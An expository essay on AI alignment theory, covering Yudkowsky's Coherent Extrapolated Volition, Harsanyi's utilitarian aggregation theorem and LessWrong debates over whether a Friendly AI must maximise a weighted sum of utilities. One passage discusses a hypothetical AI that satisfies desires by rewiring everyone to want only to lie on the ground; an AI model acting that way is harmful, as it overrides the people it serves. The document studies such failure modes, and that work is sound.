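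He wanted the AI's goals not to depend on its programmers' personalities, so he proposed basing them on traits that nearly all humans share. He pictured a person's preference as a cloud in the space of possible events, which some events satisfy strongly and others weakly. Laying everyone's clouds over one another gives a slightly larger cloud that still has a clear centre. Selfish preferences tend to cancel out, because each person's preferences favour someone different, while altruistic ones reinforce one another.

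Yudkowsky's method of overlaying shared human traits to find their centre is a kind of addition, but he gave no formula for trading one person's gains against another's. He used majority vote for disagreements about fairness. If a boy says that he should get all of a candy bar and a girl says that they should split it equally, averaging their claims would give the boy three quarters, which Yudkowsky thought unfair. If 95 per cent of humanity think the equal split is fair, and each of the other 5 per cent thinks it fairer to get the whole solar system himself, the 5 per cent have no effect on a majority vote. They would have some effect on a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and could win if they cared enough.

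### Agreement among extrapolated wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act on predictions about what people would want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. On harder questions, the AI would have to predict what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further alongside other people. It would do the same for everyone and act where the resulting wishes agreed.

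Yudkowsky expected many of these predicted wishes to be unclear. A wish has "spread" if the AI can't tell which of several things the person would want. It has "muddle" if it contradicts itself, as when a man would complain if he didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it if he did. A wish's "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is today.

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread in those wishes and no strong disagreement to counter them. It grows as more people agree and as they feel more strongly, and shrinks as more people object. A slight and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He also thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and that steering humanity into a narrow range of futures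 should take more agreement than steering it away from one. For example, he thought an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

### Coherence compared with a sum

The example of the 60 per cent and the 10 per cent resembles a sum with equal weights, except that opposition counts for more than support. If we could measure strength of feeling in a common unit, the smaller group would win an equally weighted sum whenever its members cared more than six times as much as those of the larger group.

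Suppose an AI makes a change only if the total strength of feeling for it is more than twice the total against it. Eighty-five people live on a street that is open to cars. Sixty want to close it, with a strength of 1 each, and twenty-five want to keep it open, with a strength of 2 each. The totals are 60 for closing and 50 against, which isn't enough, so the street stays open. If the street had started out closed, the totals would be 50 for opening it and 60 against, so it would stay closed. A group that added up strengths with equal weights would prefer the closed street in both cases. The factor of two is invented, but any factor of 1.2 or more gives the same result.

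This AI's ranking of outcomes is incomplete. It prefers neither the open street nor the closed one, but it isn't indifferent in the sense the vNM axioms require, because slightly improving one option for everyone wouldn't always make the AI prefer it. Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the group has a complete ranking, as it does under Harsanyi's mayor, who can compare any two options even when Ana and Ben disagree.

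Yudkowsky accepted such gaps. He allowed that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense, and he said programmers must not force people's wishes to cohere. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He also guessed that people would want the AI to find a good enough solution rather than the best possible one, and he compared the good enough solution to emergency first aid.

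The unanimity in Yudkowsky's proposal also differs from Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's proof depends on what the group does when everyone is indifferent between two lotteries. Yudkowsky discussed uncertainty about what people would want, but not how their preferences about lotteries should constrain the AI. Without a condition on lotteries, a group can respect everyone's agreement about outcomes that are certain and still combine their utilities by some method other than summing, such as multiplying them when they are all positive.

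Yudkowsky soon became less sure of the rules about coherence. Two days after writing most of the essay, he decided that he had confused a first procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world for people to live in. He now thought that the rules belonged mainly to the pleasant world. If the first procedure demanded near unanimity for every change, people might never be able to replace it with a better one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an article on the forum where many of his readers gathered, reports that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. In 2004, however, he called the essay obsolete but kept CEV as the first procedure, though he added that he might scrap it entirely in 2005. Agreement remained central in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, in which the AI would act to the extent that most existing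 people, after extrapolation, would want the same things.

### Whose wishes count

Whether an AI adds up people's wishes or looks for agreement among them, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes matter. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He imagined Dennis, who thinks that he should own the world and that any other arrangement is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asked readers what to do about Dennis, but said he would delete each reader's own name from the advice before looking at it, so nobody could recommend that the AI favour them personally.

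This is close to anonymity, the condition that d'Aspremont and Mongin used to make Harsanyi's weights equal. Deleting names rules out the mayor who favours his friend but not the mayor who favours readers, because the second can state his rule without naming anyone. Yudkowsky considered a rule of the second kind, which would give more weight to wise and kind people, and strongly disliked it because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He objected that programmers who chose the definition of wisdom themselves would be taking over the world by proxy, but he allowed that a majority of extrapolated volitions might adopt such a rule.

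He gave equal votes only to humans at the start, and let a majority of them decide whether to include chimpanzees. That majority could also exclude people. He thought it possible that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he declined to rule this out in advance, because programmers who fixed the result would be imposing their own will.

Equal votes also don't settle how to compare strength of feeling. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to increase with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", but he gave no unit for comparing Ana's emotions with Ben's, or an emotion with a philosophy. The 10 per cent who feel strongly can outweigh the 60 per cent who don't only if the AI can make such comparisons. Harsanyi's conversion ratios were meant to make them possible, but his theorem doesn't determine those ratios either.

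### No moral theory in advance

Programming the AI to maximise a weighted sum of utilities would have gone against one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for proposing CEV. He thought people who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles were bound to leave out most of what humans care about, and had made no provision for being wrong. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly proposed building a system that discovers which goals we would want it to have after reflection, instead of programming in a specific moral theory. Adding up utilities is a specific moral theory, so on this approach the system would have to discover that we would want it to do so.

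Yudkowsky wrote that if some chain of moral reasoning is so clear that any open-minded person must accept it, people's extrapolated selves will accept it, and the AI will act on it in the next round. He doubted that such reasoning exists. Harsanyi thought his axioms for policy decisions were inescapable, so he might have expected the extrapolated selves to become utilitarians. But Diamond knew the axioms and still thought the mayor should toss a coin for the allotment, and more thought wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

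If the extrapolated selves disagree about Harsanyi's axioms, the AI needs some way to combine their conclusions before it can learn which rule they prefer. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers have to choose the first procedure, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Different first procedures might lead to different final ones, but he didn't mind as long as each ended in a good world. This is reasonable if all the likely procedures end well, but it doesn't help choose between two procedures that favour different people.

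### From one agent's utility function to a group's

CEV has nevertheless acquired a reputation for combining everyone's preferences into a utility function. Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, for example, describes it as projecting human preferences "into a coherent utility function". In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote of a utility function U(x) with additive components U₁(x), U₂(x) and so on, but the components stand for drives in human psychology, not people. He said there are hundreds of these drives and argued that an AI with rough copies of the first ten would ignore all the rest. He warned in the same passage that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so the formula doesn't quite fit even one person.

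Yudkowsky's other writing does give a basis for the idea that the group has a utility function. In a June 2004 message to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI, he wrote that if a set of decisions obeys certain consistency axioms, we can summarise it with expected utility, so "wanting is deduced from deciding". He added that humanity's collective volition would be the same function that made decisions about the AI's code, not something outside the AI that the AI tried to satisfy. So if the collective volition's decisions are consistent, it has a vNM utility function. LessWrong's wiki has a shorter version of this step, in which the AI finds the desires that converge and the procedure then generates the AI's utility function.

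The vNM theorem gives the group a function W but doesn't determine how W depends on what Ana and Ben want. An AI could maximise something neither of them cares about, such as the number of bricks in the town, and still be consistent. To get a weighted sum, we also need Harsanyi's other two premises, which are that Ana and Ben have vNM utility functions too, at least after extrapolation, and that the AI respects Pareto indifference.

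Extrapolation might supply the utility functions. It resembles Harsanyi's proposal to use the preferences people would have with perfect information and perfect logic, and it might remove the inconsistencies in what they want now. But Yudkowsky allowed for muddle and spread in extrapolated wishes too. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm thought of a future AI as having a utility function over states of the world, but wrote that individual humans have incoherent preferences. They cited the economist Maurice Allais, whose examples from 1953 show that many people's choices violate the independence axiom. They didn't treat a sum as the obvious way to build the AI's function from people's wishes. The difficulties they listed for AIs that judge actions by their results included comparing different people's utilities and the strange implications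 of some methods of combining values.

They also described an AI that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. Because our desires are inconsistent and conflicting, the AI might do best by rewiring everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground. This danger depends on what the AI adds up. An AI that counts whatever desires people end up with has a reason to change those desires. Harsanyi's sum uses one fixed function for each person. If Ana would hate to become someone who only wants to lie on the ground, and the AI uses her function from before the rewiring, then rewiring her lowers her term in the sum, even if she would be content afterwards.

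The premise about indifference is harder to find in these texts. Yudkowsky came closest to it when he remarked that the collective volition is not something separate from the AI. If the AI has no purposes apart from people's, it seems to have no reason to prefer one lottery to another when nobody else does. Anyone who accepts this, and who believes that the AI and the extrapolated people all satisfy the vNM axioms, must accept that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, even if they have never heard of Harsanyi. But Yudkowsky did not state the condition on lotteries, and his rule of coherence allowed the AI to have no answer, which the axioms forbid. He therefore cannot have been tacitly relying on the theorem when he proposed CEV, though a reader who wanted the AI to have a complete and consistent ranking could easily arrive at a sum. In 2013, a post that named Harsanyi's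 theorem made the argument explicit.

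## The 2013 argument that a Friendly AI must sum utilities

AlexMennen (2013) applied Harsanyi's theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, posted on LessWrong on 5 January 2013. He began by claiming that a Friendly AI must turn everybody's preferences into one utility function. The obvious way, he wrote, is to agree on some normalisation of each person's function and then add the functions up. Many people dislike this because of utility monsters, imaginary beings who get so much more utility from resources than the rest of us that maximising the sum would give them nearly everything. He replied that "you better learn to like it", because an AI that does anything other than sum can make a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

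*Original Research on Less Wrong*, an index of significant original work on the site, lists the post under ethics and credits it to Alex Mennen. The theorem was nearly sixty years old by 2013. The post's new contributions were the application to CEV and a small change to the axioms.

### Three axioms

AlexMennen assumed the following.

1. Every person, and the AI, satisfies the vNM axioms.
2. If every person prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
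3. There are two options such that every person prefers the first to the second.

He concluded that the AI maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utility functions, for some set of weights. The second axiom is weak Pareto, in place of Harsanyi's Pareto indifference. Economists had already studied this variant, for example in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993).

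He defended the first axiom in one sentence, saying it is widely agreed to be necessary for any rational agent. For the second, he said there is something ridiculous about claiming that a group doesn't prefer what all its members prefer. The third axiom ensures that the second has cases to apply to. He thought it would almost always hold, because it holds whenever people's utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and almost all finite sets of functions are linearly independent. He wrote that even terrorists care a little about something other than the opposite of what you care about.

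This defence needs a correction. If the town can build only the library or the car park, Ana's utilities are (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1). These are linearly independent, since neither is a multiple of the other, yet Ana and Ben have opposite preferences over lotteries. In the comments he suggested counting the constant function among the functions that must be independent. Ana's and Ben's utilities add up to a constant, so they correctly fail this stricter test. For billions of people the stricter test requires billions of outcomes, but the third axiom can hold without it if there is one outcome that everybody wants to avoid. A single person who is indifferent to everything makes the third axiom false. The second axiom then never applies, so an AI with any vNM function satisfies it. Presumably we should leave such a person off the list.

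### Adding a small chance of something everyone wants

To prove that these axioms imply Harsanyi's, suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Let the first lottery give C with a small probability p and A otherwise, and let the second give D with probability p and B otherwise. Everyone prefers the first lottery, so the AI must prefer it too, however small p is. But if the AI preferred B to A, then by continuity it would prefer the second lottery for small enough p, so it can't prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it doesn't prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent between them.

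We can try this on the mayor who gives the car park 0, the library and the pool 1, and the playground 0.8. Ana and Ben are indifferent between the playground and a coin toss between the library and the car park, and both of them prefer the pool to the toss. Offer the mayor two lotteries:

| | Ana | Ben | Mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% the coin toss, 1% the pool | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| 99% the playground, 1% the coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.797 |

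Both residents want the first lottery, but the mayor chooses the second. If we raise the 1 per cent chance in both lotteries, he still overrules them until it reaches 37.5 per cent.

AlexMennen expected readers to ask what is wrong with the AI having a preference of its own when nobody else cares. He conceded that a weak preference does no harm if the AI uses it only to break ties. Strictly, though, his first axiom forbids even this, because such a preference violates continuity. If a vNM agent prefers the playground to the toss at all, some chance of the pool must be too small to change its mind. An AI that only breaks ties would give up the playground for any chance of pleasing everyone, however small.

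For the rest of the proof, AlexMennen sent readers to either Harsanyi's 1955 paper or a 1992 paper by Peter Hammond, *Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem*, and he cited nothing else. Hammond called his own proof simpler, but AlexMennen found its jargon scary and Harsanyi's proof fairly straightforward. The gap in Harsanyi's proof doesn't affect the argument, since later proofs closed it. It matters more that AlexMennen cited neither Sen nor Weymark, who had disputed a claim the post relies on.

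### How bad is it not to sum?

The argument is strong against an AI that maximises the expected value of some other formula. The group that scored outcomes by the worse-off member was such an agent, and it refused a coin flip between X and Y that both members preferred to Z. But AlexMennen summed up the theorem by saying that if anything can go horribly wrong, and the AI does not maximise a weighted sum, then something will. This claim is stronger than his axioms support, because they imply only that the AI would overrule everybody on some pair of options, not that it will ever face that pair or that anyone would lose much.

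The loss depends on how far the AI is from summing. Suppose its utility for every outcome is within 0.01 of some weighted sum. If it prefers one lottery to another, the expected weighted sum of the first can be at most 0.02 lower, because the AI's valuation of each lottery is off by at most 0.01. Its choice can therefore be horrible for every member only if it departs far from summing. "Bad for every member" refers to people's prospects before the coin lands. Afterwards, one member of the group is better off with the flip than with Z and the other is worse off.

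One commenter made the related point that the possibility of a bad result doesn't settle whether to use a strategy. We also need to know how likely the result is and how bad it would be, and summing can fail in its own ways. AlexMennen replied that if an AI violates the second axiom, adding a rule that it must take any option that is best in expectation for every person who matters would surely improve it. But the rule would stop the AI from being vNM-rational, so the original AI was worse than an irrational one.

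The patched group prefers Z to X and Z to Y, but under the new rule it prefers a coin flip between X and Y to Z, which violates independence. A critic who agrees with Diamond and Sen that a group's ranking need not satisfy independence can accept this and keep the patched AI. The patch argument defeats critics who want both an alternative formula and expected utility theory, but the case against those who reject the theory rests on the one sentence about what is widely agreed.

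Another commenter thought that AlexMennen was overselling. The commenter argued that when someone dislikes a theorem's conclusion, the right response is to ask which premise they reject, not to tell them that the mathematics leaves them no choice. The same commenter proposed using the theorem to test people who want to work on Friendly AI, by seeing whether they take it as a design requirement or look for ways to break it. Any team, the commenter thought, needs at least some people who do the latter. AlexMennen agreed with the point about premises and edited his post.

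### Equality and caution

He expected readers to ask about equality, and answered that it is good only because people are risk-averse, which their utility functions already reflect. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a vNM utility equal to the square root of their money. Giving one of them £100 and the other nothing yields a total utility of 10, while giving each £50 yields about 14.1. The sum favours the equal split without a separate term for equality. He argued that designers who add such a term risk building an AI that makes a choice humanity unanimously disagrees with.

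Even a small penalty for inequality can make the AI choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose the AI adds two people's utilities and subtracts a fifth of the gap between them. A coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then scores 0.8, since the gap is 1 either way. An outcome that gives each person 0.45 scores 0.9, so the AI chooses it, although both people prefer the flip, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. A smaller penalty has the same effect if we replace 0.45 with a number below 0.5 but close enough to it.

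AlexMennen asked rhetorically whether an equality term is so important that one would accept this. An egalitarian might well say yes, because each person in the example gives up 0.05 in expectation and in return both are sure to end up with something.

His other claim, that equality matters *only* because of risk aversion, doesn't follow from the theorem. It depends on the assumption that people's vNM utilities capture everything about how well their lives go, which Sen denied. A commenter on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed readers to Sen's objection. AlexMennen also warned that twice as much vNM utility need not match our intuitions about twice as much goodness. He used this to discredit intuitions about how to distribute utility, but it supports Sen's objection just as much.

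A commenter pointed out another way for the AI to take account of equality. If the designer cares about fairness and is one of the people the AI serves, the AI can give the designer's utility function more weight. This works because the theorem excludes only concerns that nobody in the population has.

### An AI that serves one person

This commenter had tried to refute the theorem in a long exchange. The first attempt involved three people, four outcomes and an AI whose preferences seemed to respect theirs.

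| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Coin toss between second and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Among the four outcomes, the only preference that all three people share is for the fourth over the first, and the AI shares it. AlexMennen pointed out that the second axiom also covers lotteries. All three people prefer the coin toss to the first outcome, but the AI is indifferent. The AI's utilities are Alice's plus Bob's minus Charlie's, so they are still a weighted sum, with a negative weight for Charlie.

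Someone else had asked whether the theorem says anything about the signs of the weights. He replied that Harsanyi's original axioms don't, and that his own were slightly stronger but probably still not strong enough. But if people's utility functions are linearly independent, no weight can be negative. Independence lets us find two options where everyone prefers the first by margins we choose, say 0.1 for Ana and 0.001 for Ben. If Ana's weight were −1 and Ben's 1, choosing the first option would lower the AI's total by 0.099, so it would reject what both of them want. His axioms were stronger than he thought, because weak Pareto and the third axiom already guarantee that some set of non-negative weights fits the AI's ranking.

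Zero weights are a more serious problem. The commenter then added a fourth person, Diana, whose utilities are the same as the AI's. Diana is indifferent between the coin toss and the first outcome, so the group no longer agrees about them, and the AI satisfies every axiom. The axioms also hold if the AI adopts the utility function of anyone already in the group, because the first two then hold automatically and the third doesn't depend on the AI. AlexMennen agreed. The result is a weighted sum in which all the weights but one are zero, and he admitted that being a sum of this kind "is not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations".

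This is a large concession. An AI that builds whatever Ana wants never makes a choice that everybody rejects, because Ana doesn't reject it. The argument therefore rules out the AI that subtracts a fifth of the gap, but not one that ignores everyone but Ana. Strong Pareto would exclude the second AI, but not one that gives everyone except Ana a weight of one billionth.

### Choosing the scale

People who dislike summing utilities usually worry about who gets how much, and the theorem leaves that open. The post's opening proposal assumes that people have already agreed on a normalisation. AlexMennen picks one utility function for each person, since adding them would otherwise make no sense, but his axioms don't determine which function to pick or what weight to give it.

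In the comments, he first denied that utility monsters were a problem, arguing that they only confuse our intuitions because nobody can imagine being one. He later found that he had relied on a mistaken definition in Wikipedia, and proposed instead multiplying the monster's utility function by a small number. This works, but whoever picks the number decides how much the monster's gains matter, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Another commenter predicted that most people with the skills or money to create such a future would want more than a one-in-seven-billionth share of it. He replied that they could just insist on a normalisation blatantly biased towards them, and that in theory this causes no problem because there is no objective way to define an unbiased one.

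People's concern for one another complicates the choice further. In one of his examples, an egoist cares only about his own pleasure, while an altruist cares equally about her own pleasure and the egoist's, so her utility is the average of the two. If we add their utility functions, the egoist's pleasure counts one and a half times and the altruist's half, a ratio of three to one. AlexMennen thought this seemed unfair and wanted to give the altruist's function extra weight. But no finite extra weight makes the two pleasures count equally, because her function already treats them equally and any positive weight on the egoist's function makes his pleasure count for more. The commenter replied that arguments about how to set the weights have hardly anything to do with the theorem, though they are what people have in mind when they resist summing.

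Two months later, an anonymous LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), argued that Arrow's impossibility theorem threatens CEV. The commenter Qiaochu_Yuan answered that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant than Arrow's, and warned against taking theorems too seriously, since they often fail if one relaxes their assumptions even slightly. Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to go wrong if we simply added everyone's utility functions and ignored the scaling. gwern replied that this would invite utility monsters and give people a strong incentive to become one.

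Yudkowsky had his own doubts about scaling. He imagined dividing the gains from a trade with an AI that wants only paperclips. If the calculation gave the other side a star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being he gained, he would call off the trade, even though it left him better off. He preferred to imagine an auction in which every party has the same amount of money. AlexMennen asked how his reaction was incompatible with a sum in which the paperclip maximiser's scaling factor is tiny or zero. The two are compatible, but a sum that can fit this reaction by shrinking a weight can fit the opposite reaction by enlarging it, so it doesn't help Yudkowsky decide whether his sense of fairness is right.

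### Real people and corrected people

A commenter on the January post pointed out that humans are not vNM-rational. AlexMennen thought that only a vNM-rational agent can have coherent preferences. He saw no way to combine people's preferences except to model people as having underlying vNM preferences that don't fully determine what they do. As another commenter noted, his claim about coherence isn't quite right, since someone can rank outcomes consistently when they are certain and be inconsistent only when probabilities are involved. A third commenter assumed that extrapolation would make everyone's preferences rational before the AI combined them, much as Harsanyi had proposed for people who violate the axioms.

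Differences in people's beliefs cause a similar difficulty. One reader of the 2013 argument asked whether its author knew the more recent economic literature, which contains many more negative results than positive ones. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) describes the main negative result. In 1995 Mongin showed that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people disagree about the odds, and in 1997 he attributed this to what he called spurious unanimity.

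Suppose the town could sell its plot to a developer, who will build either the library or the car park. Ana is 90 per cent sure it will be the library, and Ben is 90 per cent sure it will be the car park. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from the sale, so both prefer it to the pool. But they both prefer the sale only because they have conflicting beliefs about what the developer will build, and they can't both be right. If the library and the car park are equally likely, the sale gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, and both would be better off with the pool.

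AlexMennen replied that a Friendly AI could estimate the probabilities better than anyone else, so the second axiom could refer to what people would want if they knew the odds as well as the AI does. Someone objected that outside a few cases, such as dice, it is unclear what makes a probability accurate. The reader who had raised the issue conceded that the newer results might not be relevant to Friendly AI. The reply is sensible and fits CEV, which already relies on what people would want if they knew more. But it weakens the original argument, because the attraction of summing was that the AI would never do what everybody rejects. An AI that builds the pool overrules Ana and Ben, who both want to sell, and it satisfies the axiom only because better-informed versions of them would agree with it.

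### Who is on the list

The first version of the post did not mention that the theorem concerns a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. A commenter noticed that this left the proposal open to manipulation by anyone who could gain influence by creating, destroying or modifying people. AlexMennen added a note keeping the assumption, because an AI would be dynamically inconsistent if the population it served changed, meaning that it would later undo its own plans.

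The list of people must then be fixed from the start. By default, AlexMennen included everyone alive at the singularity, the moment when AI far surpasses us. This rewards anyone who brings more people like themselves into the world beforehand. With equal weights, two residents with Ana's tastes and one with Ben's make the library and the pool tie at 2. A third resident like Ana puts the library ahead, by 3 to 2.7. Another commenter noted that the rule also rewards killing people with different values. AlexMennen considered moving the date back to when the commenter had written, but called this and his other suggestions crude guesses. Someone replied that the same objections apply to democracy and aren't decisive against it, but that the danger here might be more like the United States launching a nuclear attack on Russia just before the singularity.

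The commenter who had asked whom the theorem should cover also argued against using whoever is alive when the AI acts. If most of humanity died and only some amoral savages survived, we might want the AI to act against their unanimous wishes. Yudkowsky had included everyone alive at the start and let a majority of them decide whether to add others. The theorem applies equally well to any of these groups and gives no reason to prefer one.

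### An indivisible slice of pie

One commenter rejected the first axiom using an example similar to Diamond's. Six people want an indivisible slice of pie. The fair solution is to roll a die, but a vNM agent can't prefer the roll to all six of its possible results. If one of the six likes pie more than the others, an AI that adds up their utilities in a common unit will give that person the slice. The commenter suspected that most ways of combining preferences violate the first axiom rather than the second, and didn't think that was inherently horrible.

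AlexMennen thought he could reach the same conclusion without requiring the AI to be vNM-rational. He required instead that no other policy be better for everyone than the AI's whole policy, given the probabilities of the choices it might face. In his example, one person's utilities for outcomes A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, and another's are 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. If it always maximizes the utility of the worse-off person, it chooses B both times, and each person's expected utility is 1. If it maximizes the sum of their utilities, it chooses A in the first case and C in the second, and each person's expected utility is 2. Both people would therefore prefer, in advance, the AI that sums.

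This is a better argument than the appeal to what is widely agreed, because it relies on what people themselves would want and doesn't assume that a group must reason like an individual. It also deals with part of the pie example. Suppose Ana gets a utility of 3 from apple pie and 1 from cherry, Ben has the opposite tastes, and the baker is equally likely to send either. If the AI tosses a coin for every slice, each of them expects a utility of 1 per slice. If it gives every slice to the one who likes it more, each expects 1.5. But when six people like the pie equally, no other policy is better for all of them than rolling a die, so the new condition allows the roll. It also allows giving the slice to the same person every time.

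Another reader asked about parliamentary models, in which delegates for different people or moral theories negotiate over what to do. AlexMennen guessed that such a parliament would violate the first axiom too. He thought this was acceptable in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal, which was meant for people unsure which moral theory is true, because they could also be unsure whether to be vNM-rational. A designer of a Friendly AI could be just as unsure about that.

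### Paperclips and staples

The longest dispute began with the suggestion that an AI should not lower anyone's expected utility below what it would be without the AI. Suppose one agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise, and another has the same preference for staples. Without the AI they will fight, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Turning the universe into paperclips would reduce the second agent's expected utility from 0.3 to 0, and turning it into staples would do the same to the first agent. Tossing a coin to choose between paperclips and staples gives each agent 0.5. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off therefore has to prefer the toss to both of its results, which violates the independence axiom. An AI that adds their utilities with equal weights is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss.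 If one agent's weight is slightly larger, the AI turns the universe into what that agent wants, without a toss.

One reader found the requirement obviously unreasonable because it would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave. AlexMennen didn't mind if some agents ended up worse off when they wanted to wage such destructive conflicts or couldn't compromise. He thought people who had time to reflect wouldn't be like that. The commenter answered that this treats CEV as a matter of altruism, when it may be closer to politics. Anyone with the power to shut the project down has a reason to do so if the AI will make them worse off, and the designers don't get to decide who has that power.

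AlexMennen then suggested that it is enough if the losers can't predict that they will lose. The commenter replied that this would have to hold even if the losers knew every detail of the design, because otherwise people would study the design and try to stop the project if it went against them. AlexMennen expected that in practice the AI would leave no one worse off, but he didn't want to build in a guarantee, because the AI's behaviour would then depend too much on how things stood beforehand.

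The two also discussed a proposal that AlexMennen attributed to Yudkowsky, in which the agents toss a coin to choose the AI's utility function. If it lands heads, they build an AI that wants paperclips, and if it lands tails, one that wants staples. Each agent expects a utility of 0.5, and either AI satisfies the vNM axioms. The commenter granted that this works but found it unsatisfying. The agents have to choose the odds themselves, and the AI only carries out the result. If they had agreed on odds of 60 to 40 because one of them was stronger, they could toss a biased coin and get an AI that is just as rational. Its weights would still be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, so they wouldn't show what odds the agents had agreed on.

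## The dispute over whether the weights do any work

AlexMennen assumed that an AI acting for everyone must satisfy the vNM axioms, mainly on the grounds that people widely agree about it. A week later, on 12 January 2013, *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan 2013) gave a reason to maximise a weighted sum that doesn't need this assumption. In the comments on this LessWrong post, Wei Dai argued that the weights might play no part in the decision.

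### A theorem about policies

Nisan wrote for a single person torn between several values, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. People like this violate the vNM axioms. For example, she might prefer being an astronaut to being a mermaid, being a dinosaur to being an astronaut, and being a mermaid to being a dinosaur. Every utility function conflicts with at least one of these preferences, so she seems to have no reason to adopt any.

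Nisan's answer concerns policies. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after any sequence of observations. For each policy p, let v₁(p) to vₙ(p) be the expected amounts of the n values. The theorem assumes that policies can be mixed: for any policies p and q and any number α between 0 and 1, there is a policy r with

vᵢ(r) = αvᵢ(p) + (1 − α)vᵢ(q) for every i.

Choosing between policies p and q by tossing a coin, fair or biased, is also a policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The theorem is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the values, c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, whose weights are nonnegative and not all zero. So if a person's policy doesn't maximise any such sum, another available policy would give her more of something she values without giving her less of anything else.

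Nisan's appendix, *Proof of fungibility theorem*, uses geometry. With two values, we can plot each policy as a point. The points at least as good as a given point p on both values form a quarter of the plane with its corner at p. If p is Pareto optimal, the attainable points touch this quarter only at the corner. Because policies can be mixed, the attainable points form a shape without dents, so a straight line through p separates it from the quarter. The slope of the line gives the weights.

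The same theorem applies if the values are Ana's and Ben's utilities. When the town can build the library, the pool or the car park, or choose among them by lottery, the pool is Pareto optimal. It maximises the weighted sum if Ana's weight is between four sevenths of Ben's and twice Ben's. The theorem depends on allowing lotteries. If the only options were X, at (1, 0), Y, at (0, 1), and Z, at (0.4, 0.4), then Z would be Pareto optimal, although no positive weights rank it first. A coin flip between X and Y gives expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than Z for both people, so Z is not Pareto optimal when lotteries are allowed.

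Harsanyi's theorem starts with a group that ranks all lotteries consistently, and the weighted sum reproduces the whole ranking. Nisan's theorem starts with one choice from one set of options. The weights give that choice the highest sum, but the sums needn't match how the agent ranks the other options, or what it would choose from a different set. Nisan pointed out that Harsanyi had assumed society has a function to maximise, and that the new theorem doesn't assume this. One commenter realised that the new theorem might therefore explain why the combined ranking should satisfy the vNM axioms.

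The result was not new. Nisan credited an earlier LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong and noted that the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics is virtually the same theorem with a different interpretation. The result is easy to confuse with Harsanyi's theorem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) attributes a version about Pareto-optimal policies to Harsanyi, while Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* treats the two as separate but closely related.

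### What can count as a value

The theorem is a reason to change only if more of each value is always better when the expected amounts of the others stay the same. A commenter tested this with food and water. Suppose you can have 1,000 units of food and no water, 1,000 units of water and no food, or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin between the first two gives you more of both on average, 500 units of each, but you die after about a day however it lands. With 100 units of each, you would live for about a hundred days.

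The reply was that food and water aren't values in the required sense. If you have three units of water, you would rather have three units of food for certain than an even chance of seven units or none, although the gamble offers more food on average. The commenter accepted this but asked whether things people do think of as values, such as total happiness and average happiness, pass the test. An egalitarian can ask the same about Ana's and Ben's utilities. If she cares how the two fare relative to each other in each outcome, she may turn down a gamble that raises Ana's expected utility and leaves Ben's unchanged, and the theorem gives her no reason to accept it.

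Wei Dai raised Diamond's problem, that someone who cares about fairness may value a coin toss for its own sake. Another commenter suggested counting the toss as part of the outcome. But the theorem requires that tossing a coin between two policies produce the average of their values, and it doesn't if the toss is part of the outcome. Nisan therefore assumed that the agent has a coin that none of its values depend on.

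### Two workshops and a fair coin

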